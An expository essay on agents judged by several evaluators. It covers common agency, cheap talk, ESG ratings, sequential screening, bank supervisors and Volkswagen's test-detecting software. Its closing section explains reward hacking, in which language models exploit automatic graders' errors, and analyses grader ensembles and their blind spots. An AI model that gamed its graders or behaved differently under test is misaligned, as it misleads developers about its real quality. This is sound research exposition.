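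Suppose an agent does n separate tasks for n principals, each of whom cares about a different one. The result of a task is the agent's effort x plus random noise with variance v, and each unit of the result is worth 1 to the principal who cares about that task. Effort costs the agent cx²/2. Each principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus, which may be negative, for each unit of result on every task. If the bonuses on a task add up to s, the agent raises its effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns, so x = s/c. The risk in the agent's pay is equivalent to a further cost of avs²/2, where a measures its risk aversion.

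If the principals acted together, they would choose s to maximise the value of the effort minus both costs to the agent:

s/c − s²/(2c) − avs²/2.

The slope of this expression is zero when s = 1/(1 + k), where k = avc.

When they act separately, principal i chooses only its own bonus sᵢ and takes the others' bonuses as given. Whatever the agent gains from the package, principal i can take back by lowering its fixed payment. It therefore maximises the combined gain to itself and the agent, which includes the bonuses that the agent receives from the others. Let uᵢ be 1 if principal i cares about the task and 0 if it does not. The expression it maximises is

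(uᵢ + others' bonuses) × s/c − s²/(2c) − avs²/2.

The others' bonuses add up to s − sᵢ. Setting the slope to zero, with those bonuses held fixed, gives

sᵢ = uᵢ − ks.

Only one principal cares about any given task, so adding up the n equations gives s = 1 − nks, or

s = 1/(1 + nk).

Because k is proportional to risk aversion, going from one principal to n has the same effect on the total bonus as multiplying the agent's risk aversion by n. The table shows the bonuses on one task when k = 1.

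| Number of principals | Bonus from the one who cares about the task | Bonus from each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

Effort is proportional to the total bonus, so with three principals the agent works half as hard at each task as it would for a single principal. The principal who cares about a task offers a larger bonus than it would if all the principals cooperated, but the others more than cancel the increase by penalising success. They do so because a negative bonus offsets part of the risk in the first principal's bonus, and an agent who bears less risk will accept a lower fixed payment. If the agent didn't mind risk, k would be zero and nobody would offer a negative bonus.

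The result depends on several assumptions. Pay changes in proportion to results, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the agent's aversion to risk does not depend on its wealth. The principals are indifferent to risk. The tasks are independent, so effort on one does not make another harder and luck on one is unrelated to luck on another. The agent either accepts all the principals' offers or leaves. Most importantly, every principal can observe the results of every task and can penalise the agent for doing well on another principal's task.

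Penalties of this kind can also exist without formal contracts. Two professors who share a research assistant can each decide how warm a letter of recommendation to write, and an interest group can campaign against a politician who has served its rivals. *Incentives for Effort* points out that if the principals could not see one another's results, or were barred from acting on them, the total bonus would return to 1/(1 + k). Such separation is hard to maintain in politics. In this model, forbidding negative bonuses would have the same effect, since a principal would then offer nothing for a task it didn't care about. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) also analyses lobbying separately for groups whose payments cannot be negative.

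The outcome can also change if monitoring depends on earlier results, as in a scheme described in *Incentives in Common Agency*. Under that scheme, if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as its wealth rises, the principals coordinate their rewards and the agent comes to treat its tasks as complementary ways of earning income.

Zhang lists conflicting principals as one of the most prominent explanations for why public firms offer weaker incentives than private ones. But much of what public bodies do is hard to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict weak incentives for that reason alone, so the difference between public and private firms does not show that Dixit's mechanism is responsible.

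### Telling two audiences the same thing

An agent whose evaluators want different things may be tempted to tell each of them what they want to hear. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when listeners can believe such an agent. *Cheap talk* means claims that take no effort or money to make and that nobody can verify. In their model, a speaker knows which of two states is true. Each of two listeners chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state.

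The speaker's *gain from honesty* with a listener is its payoff when the listener believes the truth, minus its payoff when the listener believes the opposite. A listener can rely on the speaker only if this gain is at least zero in both states. If it is negative in one, the speaker would make the same claim in both, and the claim would carry no information. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so the speaker adds the two gains.

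The numbers in the following examples are invented. In the first example, a firm knows whether it is profitable and speaks to a bond-rating agency and a trade union. Either way, it wants the agency to think profits are high and the union to think they are low.

| True state | Gain from honesty with the agency | With the union | With both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Unprofitable | −1 | 3 | 2 |

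If the firm speaks to each audience privately, neither can believe what it says. Both can believe what it says publicly, because a false claim that helps it with one audience hurts it more with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

In the second example, a firm knows whether demand for its product is high or low. It wants to tell its lenders the truth, but always wants a potential rival to think demand is low.

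| True state | Gain from honesty with the lenders | With the rival | With both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Low demand | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The rival can trust what the firm says publicly but not what it says privately, because a false public statement would also mislead the firm's lenders, and the firm would lose more from that than it would gain by misleading the rival. This is called *one-sided discipline*. If the rival is a more serious threat, the lenders' presence is no longer enough to make the public statement trustworthy.

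| True state | Gain from honesty with the lenders | With the rival | With both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Low demand | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The firm would now publicly claim low demand whether demand was high or low, so the lenders learn nothing from its public statements, though they could have believed it if it had spoken to them privately. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*. They suggest that letters of recommendation may be less honest when the candidate will read them, and that public summit meetings may be little more than posturing.

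In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public, since the sum of two non-negative gains cannot be negative. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows three types of speaker and finds cases in which private talk is informative but no public claim is credible. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory experiment, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between a speaker and the first audience.

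A speaker may also prefer to say nothing, even when both audiences would believe the truth. In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion, and each employee will leave if she learns she won't get it. The boss would lose one of them by telling the truth, but both will stay if he says nothing and each thinks an even chance of promotion is worth waiting for.

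Statements that have direct costs, and so are not cheap talk, can still create a conflict between audiences. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms could have lowered their taxes by changing how they valued the goods in their warehouses, but this would also have lowered their reported profits. Economists were puzzled that so many firms didn't switch. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the firms wanted stock market investors, who saw the same profit figures, to think they were doing well.

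### Why ESG ratings disagree

Several agencies rate large companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for investors. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 firms in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. The ESG agencies agreed most about the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least about governance, at 0.30.

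To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to *measurement*, meaning that agencies use different indicators for the same thing. For example, one might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour lawsuits against the firm. Another 38% came from *scope*, as when one agency considers lobbying and another ignores it. Only 6% came from the *weights* that agencies give to different categories. The sorting required judgement, but a different set of categories, from an accounting standards board, gave consistent results.

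These figures suggest that firms face fewer impossible demands than the low correlations might imply. A firm that treats its workers better will probably lose fewer of them and face fewer lawsuits, so it can improve its score with both agencies. A firm that only settles lawsuits quietly may improve its score with just one. Differences in scope are closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, because work on an issue that only one agency considers takes time from issues that others reward.

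The agencies' general impressions of firms also matter. An agency that rates a firm highly in one category tends to rate it highly in others. After accounting for the firm and category being rated, Berg and colleagues found that this *rater effect* explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A firm might therefore gain more from impressing one agency than from improving in any single category, though the finding doesn't show that firms try to do this.

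Berg and colleagues expect firms that receive mixed signals to invest less in improving their ESG performance, much as Dixit's agent works less for principals whose aims conflict. They also think chief executives may concentrate on one agency's rating and neglect important issues it leaves out. They did not test either prediction, and they leave the question of how companies respond to conflicting scores to further research.

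Making all the agencies use one method would remove the mixed signals, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against it. They think it would lock in an imperfect measure, give firms a single target to manipulate and discourage research into better measures.

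## What changes when the agent knows who is judging

The workshop whose inspectors want incompatible vent settings can easily satisfy both if they come on different days. It can open the vents to 60% for the air-quality inspector and close them to 40% for the noise inspector. The standards still do not overlap, but the workshop knows which one applies and no longer needs a single setting that meets both.

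The factory gains in a similar way. When it had to choose its care before chance drew an inspector, it chose 60 and earned 44 on average. If it learns who is coming and can adjust in time, it chooses 40, 60 or 80 to suit the visitor. It then always passes and earns on average

0.3 × 84 + 0.5 × 64 + 0.2 × 36 = 64.4.

The factory's average care falls only slightly, from 60 to 58. But the strict inspector always finds care at 80, and would be wrong to conclude that the factory is that careful in other years.

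### Passing two tests in turn

In *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023), agents face tests one at a time, as job candidates do in successive interviews. Once an agent passes a test, it no longer has to meet that test's requirements and can prepare for the next one. In a joint test, by contrast, the same features must satisfy every requirement at once.

The agents know all the tests and their order. They can change their features, with a penalty equal to the total distance they move, but the changes don't make them more qualified. A qualified agent is one whose original features would pass every test, so an unqualified agent can pass them all only by gaming.

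One of the examples uses two features, x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₁ is how much credit a loan applicant uses and x₂ is the applicant's savings. A savings test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1, so applicants who use more credit need more savings. A credit test then requires x₁ ≥ 1, to show some experience of borrowing. The applicant starts at (0, 0) and fails both tests.

| Route | Position at the savings test | Position at the credit test | Total cost |
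|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy both at once | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Simple zig-zag | (0, 0.25) | (1, 0.25) | 1.25 |
| Cheapest zig-zag | (0.09, 0.32) | (1, 0.32) | 1.24 |

The nearest point that both tests accept is (1, 1), at a distance of √2. On the simple zig-zag, the applicant saves 0.25, passes the savings test, and then borrows 1 to pass the credit test. Its debts are now far too large for its savings, but nobody repeats the savings test. The applicant never reaches a point that both tests accept. An applicant who can move at most 1.3 would pass the tests in turn but fail a joint test.

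### When a zig-zag is cheaper

Passing tests in turn never costs more than passing them jointly, because an agent can always move to a point that satisfies all of them and stay there. For two features and two straight-line tests, Cohen and colleagues work out exactly when it costs less. Suppose that the agent fails the first test, and that the shortest move that would pass it still leaves the agent failing the second. Write d for the length of that move, p for the distance from where it ends to the corner at which the two tests' boundaries cross, and θ for the angle at that corner of the region both tests accept. A zig-zag is cheaper if θ is less than 90° and

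tan θ < p/d.

The minimum cost of a zig-zag is then d cos θ + p sin θ, while joint compliance costs √(d² + p²). For the loan applicant, d is 0.2, p is 1.4 and tan θ is 4/3, well below p/d = 7.

The order of the tests matters. If the lender gives the credit test first, d and p both equal 1, so tan θ exceeds p/d and the applicant does best by going straight to (1, 1). Applicants who start elsewhere, such as just short of the credit requirement with no savings, could still gain from a zig-zag.

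When few points pass both tests, an agent can move much less by passing them one at a time than by satisfying both at once. Suppose an agent at (0, 0) must satisfy x₁/30 + x₂ ≥ 1 and then x₁/30 − x₂ ≥ 1. Raising x₂ helps the agent pass the first test but makes the second harder, and the nearest point that satisfies both is (30, 0), at a distance of 30. If the agent passes the tests in sequence, it can move to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), for a total distance of 3. Replacing 30 with a larger number in both tests increases the distance to the nearest point that satisfies both without limit, while the sequential total stays at 3.

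An agent gains nothing from a zig-zag if all the tests are *monotone*, meaning that raising a feature never turns a pass into a fail. The savings test is not monotone, because more borrowing can make an applicant fail it. The factory's inspectors use monotone tests, yet the factory still gains from knowing who is coming, because it pays for care every year and saves money by reducing it. The agents in *Sequential Strategic Screening* pay only to change their features and can keep them at no further cost.

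### Making the tests stricter

A firm can prevent zig-zags by testing everything at once or by using only monotone tests. If it keeps its sequence of tests, it can instead set the thresholds to account for gaming. Finding the most accurate rule against strategic agents is computationally hard even with one test, so Cohen and colleagues instead seek a rule that passes as many qualified agents as possible without passing any unqualified ones.

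If no agent can move farther than τ in total, the best defence under a mild technical condition is to make every test stricter by shifting its threshold by τ. An unqualified agent fails at least one of the original tests, so it starts more than τ away from passing the stricter version of that test and cannot pass it by any route.

This defence is hard on people who are only just qualified. With τ = 1.25, the credit test requires 2.25 instead of 1. An applicant at (1, 1), who meets both original requirements, would have to move about 2.75 to pass the stricter tests in turn, more than twice as far as anyone can move. When the firm uses the stricter tests in sequence, zig-zags still help some qualified people but can no longer help anyone else. If applicants have different budgets, a firm that allows for the largest one will reject more of the qualified people with smaller budgets.

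### When gaming has to be repeated

Unlike in that model, agents in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* can become better qualified as well as game the classifier. They move through levels with rising thresholds and rewards. At each level, the classifier promotes the agent, demotes it or, when confidence is low, leaves it where it is. As in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, a unit of gaming takes less effort than a unit of improvement, but agents must repeat it for every test, whereas they keep part of any skill they gain.

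In a simplified case with the costs from one of the model's simulations, gaming costs 0.75 per unit, improvement costs 0.80, and agents keep 90% of their skill between rounds. If an agent with no skill needs a score of 3 in every round, faking it costs 2.25 each time. An agent that already has a skill of 3 loses 0.3 between rounds, which costs only 0.24 to replace. Acquiring the skill all at once would cost 2.40, which may be more than the next promotion is worth, so small steps between levels make it easier to start improving.

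The paper's theorems compare an agent that never games with one that never improves. Each considers only the next reward when choosing its effort. When the thresholds rise gradually enough, the agent that never games spends most of its time at or near the top level. The agent that never improves sees its skill decay to nothing and stays around the highest level that an agent with no skill would find worth gaming. Never gaming also yields a higher long-run payoff if the steps between thresholds are small enough, gaming is not far easier than improvement, and the rewards are not too large.

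In the simulations, dividing the same climb into more levels increases the advantage of never gaming. But gaming costs only slightly less than improving (0.75 versus 0.80), so this is a fairly easy test. A little honesty can also make the classifiers less accurate. When agents mostly game but improve in fewer than about one round in ten, the occasional real progress lets them reach more levels at which to cheat.

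An agent that looks only at the next reward will still game the test if it can, so the theorems do not imply that agents will choose to improve. In another simulation, an agent that learned to maximise its long-term payoff sometimes put more effort into improvement than into gaming, especially when the steps were small. Knowing the later tests therefore seems to help honest agents only if they plan for those tests.

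### Banks with alternating supervisors

American banks chartered by a state have both a state and a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to its system and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors in most states have taken turns leading examinations, which take place every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. A bank qualifies for the rotation only if it received one of the two best ratings at its last examination and falls within certain size limits.

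*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this schedule to compare the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks. The calendar decides who leads each examination, whatever the bank's condition. Comparing banks that chose different supervisors would be misleading, since weak banks may seek lenient ones. The data cover about 6,600 banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

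Federal supervisors made 3,665 of the 5,946 downgrades (62%). Agarwal and colleagues say federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, though the overall ratio is about 1.6. It rises to 2.2 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors partly reversed the effect by making 55% of the upgrades.

The banks' own figures also changed with the supervisor, though by much less.

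| Reported figure, in per cent | Average | Difference under a federal supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | 16.09 | +0.07 |
| Return on assets | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer accruing interest | 1.16 | +0.04 |
| Loans at least 30 days overdue or no longer accruing interest | 2.66 | +0.04 |
| Loan growth | 2.96 | No clear difference |

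Each of these differences is less than 5% of the typical variation in a bank's figures over time, and the evidence is weakest for capital.

### Whether banks change their behaviour or their reports

The rise in bad loans probably comes mostly from reporting, because a federal examiner can make a bank admit that a loan has gone bad but doesn't make borrowers miss payments. *Financial statements and reality*, an analysis of revisions to banks' quarterly reports, found that banks with new or growing problems often understate them considerably and that examinations help bring those problems into the accounts. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, found that strict regulators are more likely to make banks correct their reports. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, they concentrated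 on errors that had inflated banks' capital.

Returns fall partly because of the same admissions, since banks must set money aside for the losses they recognise. Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the fall to these provisions and to higher spending, mainly on salaries. The extra spending and capital may be real changes in behaviour, but lending shows no clear change.

Some of the figures banks reported, including bad loans and returns, began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination. Agarwal and colleagues call this "window-dressing", which usually means making accounts look better, but these accounts seem to have moved towards the worse figures that banks reported under federal supervisors. Banks may therefore have been admitting problems before an examiner could find them. The 2013 paper describes this pattern without giving the estimates.

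Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors oversaw the banks at the same time. After it began, ratings improved by 0.08 points and reported loans at least 90 days overdue fell by 0.15 percentage points, compared with similar banks outside the scheme. Changes in capital and returns were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. As in the screening model, judging in turn was more lenient than judging jointly, though here that may simply be because the stricter supervisor led only half the examinations.

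#### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the professional association of state regulators, wrote to the researchers about a January 2012 draft. CSBS (2012) objected that state and federal examiners share information and often work together, so a rating may not be the lead agency's own. It added that supervisors can change ratings between examinations, and that a bank's condition may worsen between visits for reasons unrelated to who examines it.

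Worsening conditions alone are unlikely to explain the results. With thousands of banks at different points in the rotation, conditions should worsen before state examinations about as often as before federal ones. Cooperation between supervisors would probably make their ratings more alike, so the real difference in their standards could be larger than the measured one. Supervisors may also have brought in federal examiners early when they expected trouble, which would be a more serious problem. Most examinations followed the schedule fairly closely, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

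CSBS also denied that a harsher rating must be the correct one, arguing that state examiners may understand local conditions better. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks were more likely to become "problem banks" later if federal supervisors had rated them more harshly than state supervisors had. This could be evidence that the harsher ratings were right, but a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so the finding partly uses supervisors' earlier opinions to predict their later ones. The ratings show that the supervisors differed, but they are weaker evidence about who was right.

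The association was especially offended by the suggestion that banks had captured their state regulators. The 2012 working paper, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues), had named capture as a partial explanation for the differences between states. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including regulators' hope of later jobs in banking. It instead attributed state leniency to concern for the local economy and a shortage of trained staff.

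### A car that recognised the test

The banks knew which supervisor came next, but between visits they still had to run their business under rules that applied all year. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect whether they were being tested at all. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels switched on the full emission controls only during an emissions test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level in normal driving. US law prohibits such software as a *defeat device*.

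Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation on how the software detected a test. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, inputs that matched the federal test procedure. On a test bench, for example, a car's driven wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still.

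Volkswagen needed to pass emissions testing because every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the EPA, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* puts the number of affected cars in the country at roughly 482,000.

A device like this would be very valuable to the factory. Suppose the cost of care is spread evenly over the year and an inspection lasts one day. Keeping care at 80 all year costs 64, but keeping it there only for the inspection costs about 0.18. The factory would meet the strictest inspector's standard at every inspection and take no care on the other 364 days. A stricter standard would then make almost no difference to its behaviour or costs.

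Strict standards may even encourage cheating when monitoring is poor. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a working paper by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who analysed roadside measurements of 288,350 vehicles in Europe from 2000 to 2012. They estimated that each 1% tightening of the nitrogen oxide standard raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. They argue that a stricter limit costs more to meet, which makes the penalty for cheating small by comparison. Carmakers did reduce emissions on expensive models, whose profit margins could cover the cost, and on low-powered ones, whose buyers cared less about performance.

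This is weaker evidence about defeat devices in particular, because a car can also exceed the limit on the road when its maker tried to meet the limit and failed. Chopra distinguishes such failures from Volkswagen's deliberate use of a gap in monitoring.

The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (The Auto Channel, 2015) reports that a week later the agency told manufacturers it would add evaluations to look for defeat devices. Testing cars in conditions their software cannot recognise removes Volkswagen's advantage, much as assigning inspectors at random and without notice would remove the factory's advantage.

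## Optimising against several imperfect graders at once

Volkswagen's engineers had to understand the emissions test before they could write software that recognised it. However, a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a question, can come to exploit its evaluators' weaknesses without anyone understanding them. Its developers have it produce many answers, score them automatically and favour the ones that score highest, including some that score highly only because an evaluator made a mistake.

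### Selecting and training by score

People cannot score millions of answers, so developers use automatic graders, which are usually language models. Developers train one kind, the *reward model*, on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Another kind is a general-purpose language model that receives a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". It checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

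Developers use these scores in two ways. In *best-of-K* selection, the model writes K answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, so the model stays the same. In *reinforcement learning*, developers adjust the model after each batch of answers to make high-scoring answers more likely. After hundreds or thousands of steps, it may write answers it would hardly ever have written at the start. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score if the model moves too far from the original.

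Either method favours answers that the grader overrates, as well as good ones. Suppose a grader wildly overrates one answer in a thousand. Somebody who checks ten answers will probably miss the problem, but a set of 10,000 will contain about ten such answers, and one of them will probably get the highest score. Reinforcement learning would make such answers more common. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*. To detect it, they also score the answers with a better grader that they keep out of training, often called the *gold* grader. Typically both scores rise at first, and then the gold score falls while the training score keeps rising.

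### Three ways to combine graders

Using several graders should help if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_J from J graders into one:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the score from whichever grader is strictest on that answer
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, so that answers on which the graders disagree lose points.

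The invented scores below show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools two graders | 3 | 10, 10, 3 | 7.7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Excellent, but one grader dislikes it | 9 | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Fools all three | 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If only the first three answers are available, the mean selects the one that fools two graders. The minimum and the penalised mean avoid it and select the sound answer, but they also reject the excellent one because a single grader wrongly dislikes it. If the fourth answer is available, all three rules select it, although it is the worst. (Taking the highest score instead would reward any answer that fooled even one grader.)

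Taking the minimum score applies the maximin rule to graders instead of inspectors. If at least one grader does not overrate a given answer, the minimum cannot exceed that answer's true quality, and this grader can differ from one answer to the next. An answer with a minimum of 6 is then worth at least 6, however long the search took. Coste and colleagues conclude that under this condition, optimising the minimum will not lead to overoptimisation. That is slightly too strong, because moving from the excellent answer to the sound one raises the minimum from 4 to 6 but lowers the true quality from 9 to 6.

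Taking the minimum score also requires the graders to use the same scale. A reward model learns only which of two answers is better, so adding 5 to all its scores for a question would fit the training data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum is meaningless if each grader has its own arbitrary offset, since it may just be the score from the grader with the lowest offset. They changed the training method to keep the scores centred near zero.

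### How many graders a panel is worth

Suppose each grader's score is the true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ. The sum of J errors has a variance made up of J individual variances and J(J − 1) covariances, each averaging ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

Var = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

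With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks to σ²/J. With positive correlation, it never falls below ρσ², however many graders there are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of graders, the number of independent graders whose average would be equally accurate:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging their scores reduces the typical size of the error by 18%, compared with 55% if their errors were independent.

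| Number of graders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

When graders' errors are correlated, adding more graders soon adds little. If the correlation is 0.6, expanding a panel from five graders to ten adds the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent grader. Replacing the original five with graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 adds the equivalent of almost one.

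Real graders seem to share many errors. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three inexpensive language models from different companies with two classifiers, which return only probabilities. All five graders judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch expected more variety, but on criteria with several levels, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

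Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the errors that one classifier, Jev, made with the highest confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. Some of this agreement may come from a difference in convention, because most of the graders placed texts lower on the scale than human raters did. Shared harshness would do little harm in training if it affected all answers equally.

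### Choosing the best of K answers

The average error matters less than the largest one that a search can find. Suppose the panel's errors are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance v. The chance that an error exceeds t then falls roughly as exp(−t²/2v). Among K answers, the expected number of errors above t is about K times that, which drops to one when

t = √(2v log K),

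where log is the natural logarithm. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the panel's score for the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most

b + √(2v log K).

Here b is the amount by which the panel overrates every answer to that question, so it raises the scores without changing which answer scores highest. On average, the true quality of the panel's top-scoring answer is at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best of the K answers.

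The table gives √(2v log K) when each grader's errors have a variance of 1.

| Answers to choose from | One grader | Five graders, ρ = 0.6 | Five independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The bound grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises it by only 41%. But the benefit of a correlated panel is also modest. Five graders with a correlation of 0.6 choosing among 10,000 answers have the same bound as a single grader choosing among about 525.

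These are upper limits, and the actual losses can be much smaller. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. Suppose quality also varies between answers with a variance of 1 and is independent of the errors. A panel of five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, choosing among 100 answers, then overstates the winner's quality by about 1.3, roughly half the bound. The winner's true quality is about 1.9 above average. Choosing among 10,000 answers raises the overstatement to 2.0, but it also raises the winner's true quality to 3.0 above average.

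Ordinary random error explains why scores overstate quality but not why quality eventually falls. Quality falls only if errors become larger or more common as the search reaches unusual answers, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. This is more likely in reinforcement learning because the model moves towards whatever earned high scores before. Afrin and Shihab's bound covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain as well behaved as before, given everything the search has already found. They note that this condition can fail when the model is learning from the graders.

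Best-of-K selection does not always make gold scores rise and then fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) did not find this pattern when selecting from as many as 256 answers, so the researchers looked for it in reinforcement learning instead.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

When three graders all score an answer 8, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 2 with each grader overrating it by 6. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only those scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any set of scores. If we add an amount h to the assumed quality of an answer and subtract h from every grader's error, the shared error changes, but every score and every measure of disagreement stays the same.

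Disagreement measures only the part of the errors that differs between graders. If the graders are equally accurate and have the same offset on a question, the expected variance of their scores is

σ² (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

This approaches zero as ρ approaches 1, which is also when averaging helps least. Graders who disagree a lot may have an accurate average because their errors cancel, and graders who agree perfectly may all be wrong. The penalty for disagreement therefore offers no protection in the case described in the fourth row of the earlier table.

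Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a mathematical check, a human expert or a grader outside the panel. If an outside grader underrates an answer by 3, all the panel's graders appear to overrate it by an extra 3, so the outside grader's mistake looks like a shared error in the panel. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect by using two outside graders whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Such a pair may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside graders from different model families, the scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

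This also makes their estimate of 1.5 effective graders uncertain. Random errors in the outside grader would make the panel look less independent than it is, while mistakes it shares with the panel would make the panel look more independent.

### The experiments of 2023

The first large experiments on these rules had more hopeful results. Coste and colleagues used a synthetic setup introduced by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model, the gold grader, stands in for human opinion. Their gold grader had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It compared pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on those comparisons. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the comparisons at random to imitate disagreement between people.

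"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests three ways to combine scores from five reward models trained on the same data with different random starting points: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Each was used to optimise a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean showed some when the training data included reversed comparisons. All three methods improved the final score from the gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement, over the average single grader. The improvement was about 30% with clean data and as much as 75% with reversed comparisons.

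Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the penalised mean reduced it, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single grader, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied three tasks: summarising online posts, answering requests helpfully, and writing faithful summaries of news articles. They used human comparisons for the first two. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained base models. (*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text.) The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But for the first two tasks, when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different base models chose different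 answers more than half the time.

Reward models that shared a base model shared more errors, so when one overrated an answer, the others tended to overrate it too. Panels drawn from five different bases therefore worked better than panels with a single base, and both did better than individual reward models. Coste and colleagues used single-base panels in their experiments.

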